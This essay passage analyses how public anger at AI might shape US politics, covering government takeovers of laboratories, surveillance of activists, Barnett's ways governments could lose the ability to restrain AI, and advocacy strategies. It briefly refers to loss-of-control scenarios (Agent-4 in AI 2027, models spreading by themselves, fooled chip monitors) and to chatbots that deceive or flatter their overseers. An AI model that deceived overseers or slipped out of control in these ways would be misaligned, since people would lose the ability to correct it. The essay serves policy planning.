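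The third argument is the strongest, because a company that calls its own product an extinction risk makes a ban sound like common sense. The second is weaker. The essay predicts that these voters will mobilise as soon as they have a movement to join, but American polls suggest that few people who fear AI make it a political priority, and that more want to slow it down than stop it.

The essay's historical example is Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol for thirteen years even though many people enjoyed drinking it. The campaign for it was professional and well organised, which fits the essay's argument, but it was slow. The Anti-Saloon League, its leading pressure group, began in 1893, and the constitutional amendment was ratified in 1919. A movement against AI could grow faster online, but it would still have to win offices and pass laws.

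If such a movement won, its leader might keep AI for the government. A ban on AI companies would probably exempt the military and intelligence agencies, as the EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses. As president, the leader could truthfully say that the companies had lost their power, but would still have access to the strongest models after the public had lost it.

Leaders have kept tools they criticised before taking office. Barack Obama attacked warrantless surveillance as a candidate, but his administration continued to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until Congress ended the programme in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. A populist who used AI systems in place of analysts would have fewer employees who might leak.

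### Why voters might prefer a takeover to a treaty

One reader of *AI 2040* objected that voters angry at AI companies would support a government takeover instead of the scenario's treaty with China. This is a serious objection, because a takeover would punish companies people dislike and could pay for a dividend. It also wouldn't require anyone to trust China, and a candidate could explain it in one sentence. A treaty would involve inspections and years of negotiation, and would leave the companies in business.

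The Associated Press reports that interest in public stakes now extends from Sanders to Trump and even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. This supports the objection, but a stake is much milder than a takeover, and Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it. Many voters also trust neither party on AI, so they may not want either one to run the laboratories.

The government could take over the American AI laboratories before it signs a treaty with China. The president could then promise China that the laboratories would stop, without having to persuade their owners or win a lawsuit. But the president would also gain more from continuing the race, because the government would own the result. Voters who had demanded the takeover to slow AI down would then need some other way to make the president slow it.

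### Threats, violence and surveillance

Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that, amid local opposition to data centres, officials have faced threats and police have arrested residents at public meetings. An arrest doesn't prove violence, since police can also arrest someone for disrupting a meeting.

Company leaders can pay for guards, which county commissioners usually don't have. SpaceX spent $4 million in a year on Elon Musk's private security firm, twice as much as two years earlier, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*. A researcher cited by The Soufan Center (2026) expects attackers to turn to local officials as executives become harder to reach. If threats drive those officials out of office, or lead a state to take over their planning decisions, violence by opponents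 of AI will have weakened one of the few vetoes those opponents have.

Federal agencies have begun to treat this as a security problem. The magazine WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports in which the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and regional intelligence centres warn about "anti-technology extremists". Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* argues that the threat of terrorism could give the administration a convenient reason to watch peaceful protesters too. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* mentions that the documents also include an assessment by New York City's counterterrorism bureau, so the interest is not only federal.

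AI companies may also monitor their critics. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports on one such effort in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. A company has good reason to look out for threats against its staff, but a system that also tracked lawful campaigners could discourage people from organising.

Omar Wasow's research on Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 suggests how violence and repression might affect a movement's chances. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by about two percentage points, and they drew particular attention when the authorities responded with force. Violent protests shifted public concern towards order and probably pushed some white voters to the Republicans in 1968. The effect on votes may differ for AI, which divides the parties much less than civil rights did. But an attack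 on an AI laboratory could make voters more willing to accept surveillance, while heavy policing of peaceful protesters could bring the movement new supporters.

### When each outcome is more likely

With Congress and the presidency held by different parties, it is easier for the president to concentrate control over AI by executive action than for Congress to spread it by law. The new Democratic Congress is unlikely to give Trump major new powers, but he can veto bills that would spread control. He can also keep using the government's existing shares in companies, contracts and emergency laws. A president elected in 2028 would inherit those tools, and politicians who object to them now may find them useful once their own party holds the presidency.

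Congress has more influence when it acts before a crisis. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that lawmakers did not pass the Defense Production Act to let Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies". She and Senator Andy Kim warned that such threats could destroy bipartisan support for a strong version of the law. When the law comes up for renewal, Congress can make its renewal conditional on addressing that complaint. But after an attack on the power grid, few members would want to be responsible for letting emergency powers lapse.

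Independent courts help only if somebody sues. Rozenshtein notes that a judge can sometimes block an order within days, which is fast enough even for an 18-month takeoff. But an AI company depends on the government for contracts and sometimes for export licences, so it may quietly comply with a demand instead of suing. No judge then rules on whether the demand was legal, and the public may never hear of it. States are better placed to resist because they don't need the president's permission to sue, and their attorneys general often gain politically from a fight with Washington.

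Whether a backlash spreads power or concentrates it may depend mostly on how fast AI advances. In a ten-year takeoff, Congress would have time to set up a commission, courts could finish an antitrust case, and voters could replace a president who abused either process. In an 18-month takeoff, almost every timely response would come from the executive. The angrier the public is, the more pressure there would be to use emergency powers, so a backlash meant to rein in a handful of companies could put all of them under the control of one office.

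## When and where political action can still change the outcome

In a fast takeoff, the president makes most emergency decisions, so voters have more influence before the emergency than during it. People who want to change how a scenario ends therefore need to identify which decisions come early enough to influence, and which of those make later ones possible.

### Intervention points with and without voters

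In *AI 2027*, very few people make the decisions that matter, and they make them late. China steals the weights of Agent-2 (the numbers that make up a trained model) in February 2027, so better security in January might have protected the American lead. Ten people vote on Agent-4 in October. In *AI 2040*, the outcome depends on a president making China an offer. Once voters have influence, other, earlier decisions become important, though each has less effect on its own.

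| Decision | Who makes it | When it has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| *Where voters hardly matter* | | |
| Stop using a suspect model | Laboratory leaders and a few officials | Within weeks of the first evidence |
| Protect models from theft | Laboratories and security agencies | Before the model exists |
| Slow or merge the companies | The president | Before one company is far ahead |
| Agree on limits with China | Two governments | While both can still count chips |
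| *Where voters matter* | | |
| Pick candidates with a position on AI | Primary voters | Early 2028 |
| Regulate developers and data centres | States | In any session, unless Congress overrides them |
| Respond to an accident | Congress, states and the president | In the first months |
| Compensate displaced workers | Congress | Before layoffs spread |
| Reveal what laboratories run internally | Congress or states | Before AI does most AI research |

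Primaries matter because candidates from the same party tend to agree on health care and taxes, so even a voter who cares only slightly about AI has a reason to choose between them based on it.

States have passed far more AI laws than Congress. Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) counted 109 state AI laws and 28 state data-centre laws enacted by 1 July. Few of them affect how companies train models, but they keep state lawmakers involved alongside Congress. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws.

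### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Some of these decisions can be made only for a limited time. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that wanted to restrain AI in a few years would still be able to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, but the paper is about keeping that option open, and its argument doesn't depend on halting now.

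The paper starts from a plan for restraint in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. They would let rivals check these measures. People could keep using existing models.

The plan focuses on training because it is easier to detect than running a model. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted, because the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

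Barnett describes fifteen ways to lose the option, in four groups:

| What governments lose | How it could happen | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Chips or chip factories spread too widely to track, or someone fools the monitors | Difficult, though they can repair monitoring |
| A compute limit that works | Better algorithms, new methods, training across many small clusters, failed limits on research | Difficult or almost impossible |
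| The chance to prevent a dangerous model | A company trains one, its weights get out, or it spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Political support | Dependence on AI, company influence, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement, a less cooperative world | Mixed |

How long a compute limit would work is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Estimates of how much they reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years at the slow rate and about three at the fast rate, if the chips and the training time stayed the same. At the fast rate, a compute limit would be almost useless before the next president took office.

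Barnett considers public dependence on AI one of the political obstacles that are difficult to reverse. Businesses, armies and households may come to rely on AI, and investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. People may also grow attached to AI companions or expect medical breakthroughs. This dependence gives AI companies more influence, which they can use to promote further dependence.

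A public that is hostile to AI can still depend on it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), only 17% of adults expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years, but 67% had used it at least a few times in the past month and 57% expected it to help medical research. A plan that lets people keep the models they already use is much easier to defend to these voters than one that shuts off every model.

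Barnett rates five changes almost impossible to reverse, all of them technical. Three of the four rated reversible are political: company influence, refusal of inspections and weak enforcement. A public that becomes alarmed late can therefore still replace its government, although it can't recall a model. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt the optimistic ones, since voters may find it harder to reduce companies' influence once the state no longer needs voters' work.

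### Which steps have to come first

Barnett thinks nobody will recognise a point of no return until after it has passed, and recommends acting early. That advice is more useful with an order attached, because Congress will not do everything at once. The paper's ratings suggest one:

1. **Disclosure.** Governments can't know when to act without regular reports on what laboratories' best models can do, how much research those models do, and what has gone wrong. Barnett adds protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors, like those at American nuclear plants.
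2. **Tracking chips.** Most computing power is still in a few large data centres. Every chip that a company sells to a small or unknown buyer makes a later count harder, and no treaty can limit chips that neither side can find.
3. **Authority to stop a training run.** Some official needs this power before companies train a model that can automate AI research, because afterwards restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less.
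4. **A treaty.** Talks can start at any time, but each government will want to see the other's chips and laboratories before it relies on a promise. (Ngo's case for passing domestic laws first points the same way.)

Congress can compensate workers separately, but how it funds the compensation matters. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, Anton Leicht prefers corporate income taxes to taxes on AI use, and thinks giving the government shares in AI companies would backfire. Payments to households would also fall in a slowdown if they depended on AI shares, and funding them from general taxes would avoid that loss.

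Tracking chips has a drawback that Barnett mostly leaves aside. The paper suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and having them rent computing power from large cloud companies. That makes chips easier to count, but it also strengthens a few companies and gives whoever runs the monitoring a way to cut off opponents. Before the equipment is installed, a law would need to settle who may use that power. Local opposition can also undermine tracking if a data centre that an American county rejects is built instead in a country that won't allow inspections.

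Congress may have little time to act. At the start of 2026, Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* predicted deadlock until the midterms, then a brief opening in the new Congress that would close around late 2027, when presidential candidates would rather campaign on AI than settle it. The first part of that forecast has held up. If the second part does too, Congress has about ten months. A law passed in October 2027 with an 18-month delay would take effect in April 2029, well after Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do all of a company's coding. Reporting rules are a better use of the opening than measures that depend on a new agency, because companies could start sending reports almost at once.

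### Preparing plans for a crisis

Many people who work on AI policy expect a shock to make their proposals possible. *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, named after the last weeks before Covid took over public life, warns that once a crisis starts, officials have no time to think and use whatever plans and advisers they already have. The essay urges every AI organisation to list specific tasks for the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and to update the list twice a year. The author says some people found this kind of planning very helpful in the response to the Hugging Face break-in.

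*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the response to a shock could easily be good or bad, so preparation can make a large difference. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the US government turned existing reports on intelligence reform into law, but it also went to war with Iraq, an enemy it already had in mind.

American drug law is a clearer example of a plan that was ready. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, largely about prices, and his bill was in trouble by the summer of 1962. Americans then learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and that one reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the American market. Within three months Congress passed a law that made companies prove their drugs worked but left out Kefauver's main proposals on prices.

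A ready proposal can also fail. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, senators had a bipartisan measure on background checks with strong public support. It got 54 votes in April 2013, six short of the 60 it needed.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht gives several reasons not to count on a shock. Harm may build up too slowly to make headlines, for example if companies hire slightly fewer graduates each year. Investigators may not discover AI's part in a cyberattack or an epidemic until attention has moved on. The first big shock may concern a minor problem, such as a deepfake that causes a market panic, and politicians who have taken positions on that problem will be slow to change them. If the shock is a wave of layoffs, officials will call unions and employers rather than AI safety experts.

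The argument about late discovery is the strongest. It suggests creating a standing team of investigators, like those who examine air crashes, who could establish within days whether AI contributed to a disaster. Leicht's claim that near misses hardly count is less convincing. Thalidomide was mostly a near miss for the United States. According to Bullock, the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 changed what Trump administration officials said and did about AI risk, although it reported an ability rather than an attack.

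Alarm doesn't always lead to restraint, though. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that a government may respond by making society more resilient instead of preventing dangerous development. For example, a government could use Mythos to justify stronger defences for banks and hospitals without limiting the next model. Waiting for a crisis is also dangerous if the crisis is the release of a model that nobody can recall.

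### Building public demand now

A second group of advocates would rather not wait. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, argues that AI safety researchers will never match the industry's money and need allies among voters, workers and customers. They had few such allies at the time. The month before, a march on Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

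Alex McCoy, an organiser at the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that successful protests would be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy sees all four as symptoms of a few investors and executives gaining enormous, unchecked power.

Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, raises four objections:

- Safety policy keeps changing, while movements hold on to their demands. A campaign for a particular compute limit in 2023 would now be defending an outdated number.
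- Larger causes, such as hostility to big corporations, would probably take the movement over.
- Politicians would dismiss public opposition as something donors had paid for. Leicht thinks 99 senators voted to protect state AI laws in 2025 because the opposition looked genuine.
- The public would blame respectable researchers for the movement's most extreme members.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a movement can demand an institution and let it set the specific numbers. A demand like "Nobody trains the next model without permission" would still apply if the technology changed. The worry about extremists is harder to dismiss. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, a protest group that condemned the attack. Transformer replies that organised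 politics gives angry people something better to do. That is plausible, but one attack is too little evidence to tell whether it is true.

Leicht would prefer several narrow groups, each speaking for people with a definite interest, such as artists or young people. These groups would be harder for another cause to take over, but they would find it harder to agree on a limit to AI training, because such a limit is nobody's particular interest.

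### Keeping AI out of party conflict

The third strategy is to settle the difficult questions before the parties start fighting over them. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that once an issue becomes prominent, policy on it depends on the general political mood. Voters would blame AI for unemployment from any cause, and politicians would fit AI into whatever they were already campaigning about. Leicht accepts publicity for measures that can't pass without it, such as large payments to displaced workers, but wants rules that need precision, such as those for the most advanced models, to be negotiated away from public attention.

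Leicht admits to being troubled that this postpones the public's say. The reply is that elected officials are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, and voters can then judge the result. That works if the rules are easy to change later, but less well for decisions that Barnett considers irreversible, since voters in 2028 couldn't undo them.

Early state laws give the strategy some support. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The parties cooperated when sponsors relied on academics and kept AI out of older disputes. Colorado's sponsors, for example, presented facial recognition as a question about schools as well as policing. Businesses threatened by AI sometimes helped. In Idaho, the bail industry had reason to support rules for software that helped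 judges decide whom to release before trial.

Much of this agreement was shallow. Jacobson and colleagues call it "pseudo-consensus" because Republicans may have accepted light rules as the most they would allow, while Democrats may have accepted them as a first step. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it describes a period when few voters had an opinion about AI.

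The parties have since moved apart on who should be trusted, more than on whether to worry:

- Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found similar levels of concern in both parties but a wide gap in trust in the United States to regulate AI.
- OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to a Harris poll for Axios (2026).
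- The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues in the survey.

A treaty or a licensing agency gives power to particular officials, so it will run into this distrust even if both parties' voters want AI under control.

But publicity doesn't always divide politicians. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September 2026, at the height of public alarm, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were together pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Quiet negotiation also depends on some fear of the public. Leicht warns companies that if they refuse every compromise, they will face angrier opponents and worse laws later. That warning is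 credible only if somebody can mobilise those opponents.

Disclosure is a good candidate for quiet agreement because both parties accepted similarly light measures in the states. Winning the authority to stop a training run would probably take a crisis or sustained public pressure.

### Electricity bills, jobs and children's safety

The complaints that move voters are mostly not the dangers in the scenarios. Nobody in *AI 2027* loses control of Agent-4 because of a utility bill. Whether a coalition formed around bills helps with Agent-4 depends on what it asks for:

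| Complaint | A remedy that leaves laboratories alone | A remedy that also helps with the scenarios' risks |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Developers pay for their own power supply | Building permits that require owners to report their chips and allow inspections |
| Jobs | Payments and retraining | Reports on how much work AI does, including research at AI companies |
| Children's safety | Age checks | Tests for deception and flattery before release |

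The remedies in the last column give someone outside the company information about its models or chips, or the power to refuse. Leicht recommends this approach for child safety in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*. A chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager has a similar fault to a research system that tells its supervisors what they want to hear, so tests for one could help with the other, while age checks would address neither. Leicht also advises building the safety measure into the popular measure, because negotiators will drop a separate clause on advanced AI as soon as it gets in the way.

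A coalition diverts effort from slowing AI when companies can meet its demands cheaply. If a developer pays for its own power plant, household bills stop rising, the neighbours lose interest and the data centre opens. The people who wanted to slow AI have then spent a year helping to remove one of the main objections to it. With Kefauver's bill, the concern about prices was the one dropped, since the senator's campaign on drug prices produced a safety law that left prices alone.

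Mixed coalitions are better at blocking policies than at designing them. Leicht notes in *Seductive Salience* that the opponents of a federal ban on state AI laws included musicians, populists and people who fear extinction. They only had to agree to oppose the ban, but they want different things now that Congress is discussing what to do. Advocates concerned about the scenarios' risks can probably rely on such allies to defend state laws, but will probably have to write and promote a limit on AI training largely by themselves.

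### Putting voters into scenarios

Scenario writers could test many of these claims. To show how a policy can be stress-tested, the AI Futures Project uses the example of a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In the world of *AI 2027*, such a law might prevent some reckless releases, but it would do little about Agent-4, which OpenBrain uses only internally.

The same test can include voters. Suppose a disclosure law had been in force in January 2027 of that story, when OpenBrain was keeping Agent-2's full abilities secret. OpenBrain reports to the government, but the White House, which wants to beat China, classifies the report. The law therefore also has to guarantee briefings for members of Congress from both parties. An opposition majority could then hold hearings long before the leak. The exercise shows that the law needs the briefing guarantee, though it doesn't prove that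 disclosure works.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal suggested that scenario writers also name the people they assume may decide, those who may overrule them, and those who will comply without enforcement. Every scenario makes such assumptions, and the group's reply to another reader sets a reasonable standard for them. If a plan needs a major actor to go against its incentives, that counts against the plan unless its proposer can explain why the actor would do so.

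Tabletop exercises could supply some of the explanations. In the AI Futures Project's version, each participant pursues the goals of an assigned role, which keeps the story roughly consistent with everyone's incentives. Public anger can change little in such a game unless a player can act on it. Organisers could add a House leader, a governor, a senator facing re-election and several groups of voters, and let them replace the president on a fixed date, refuse a building permit or go on strike. County officials and union organisers would play these roles better than AI researchers, who tend to attribute their own worries to the public. Running the same exercise with and without the new players would show how much they affect the outcome.

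Scenarios with several branches would help too. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, gives British government departments five scenarios to test policies against. It deliberately leaves out any action by the British government, and it includes public trust only as part of one of its six main uncertainties, the adoption of AI. That makes sense for a common baseline, but a department can't use it to find out whether voters would keep a policy in place. An earlier edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, included research on how members of the public saw its scenarios, which would be a good starting point for writing public reactions into the scenarios themselves.

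An American version could begin with only four branches, based on whether a serious AI accident happens before November 2028 and whether the winner of that month's presidential election promised to slow AI. A policy that works only if the accident happens and a candidate who promised to slow AI wins covers one of those branches, and its supporters would need a different plan for the other three.
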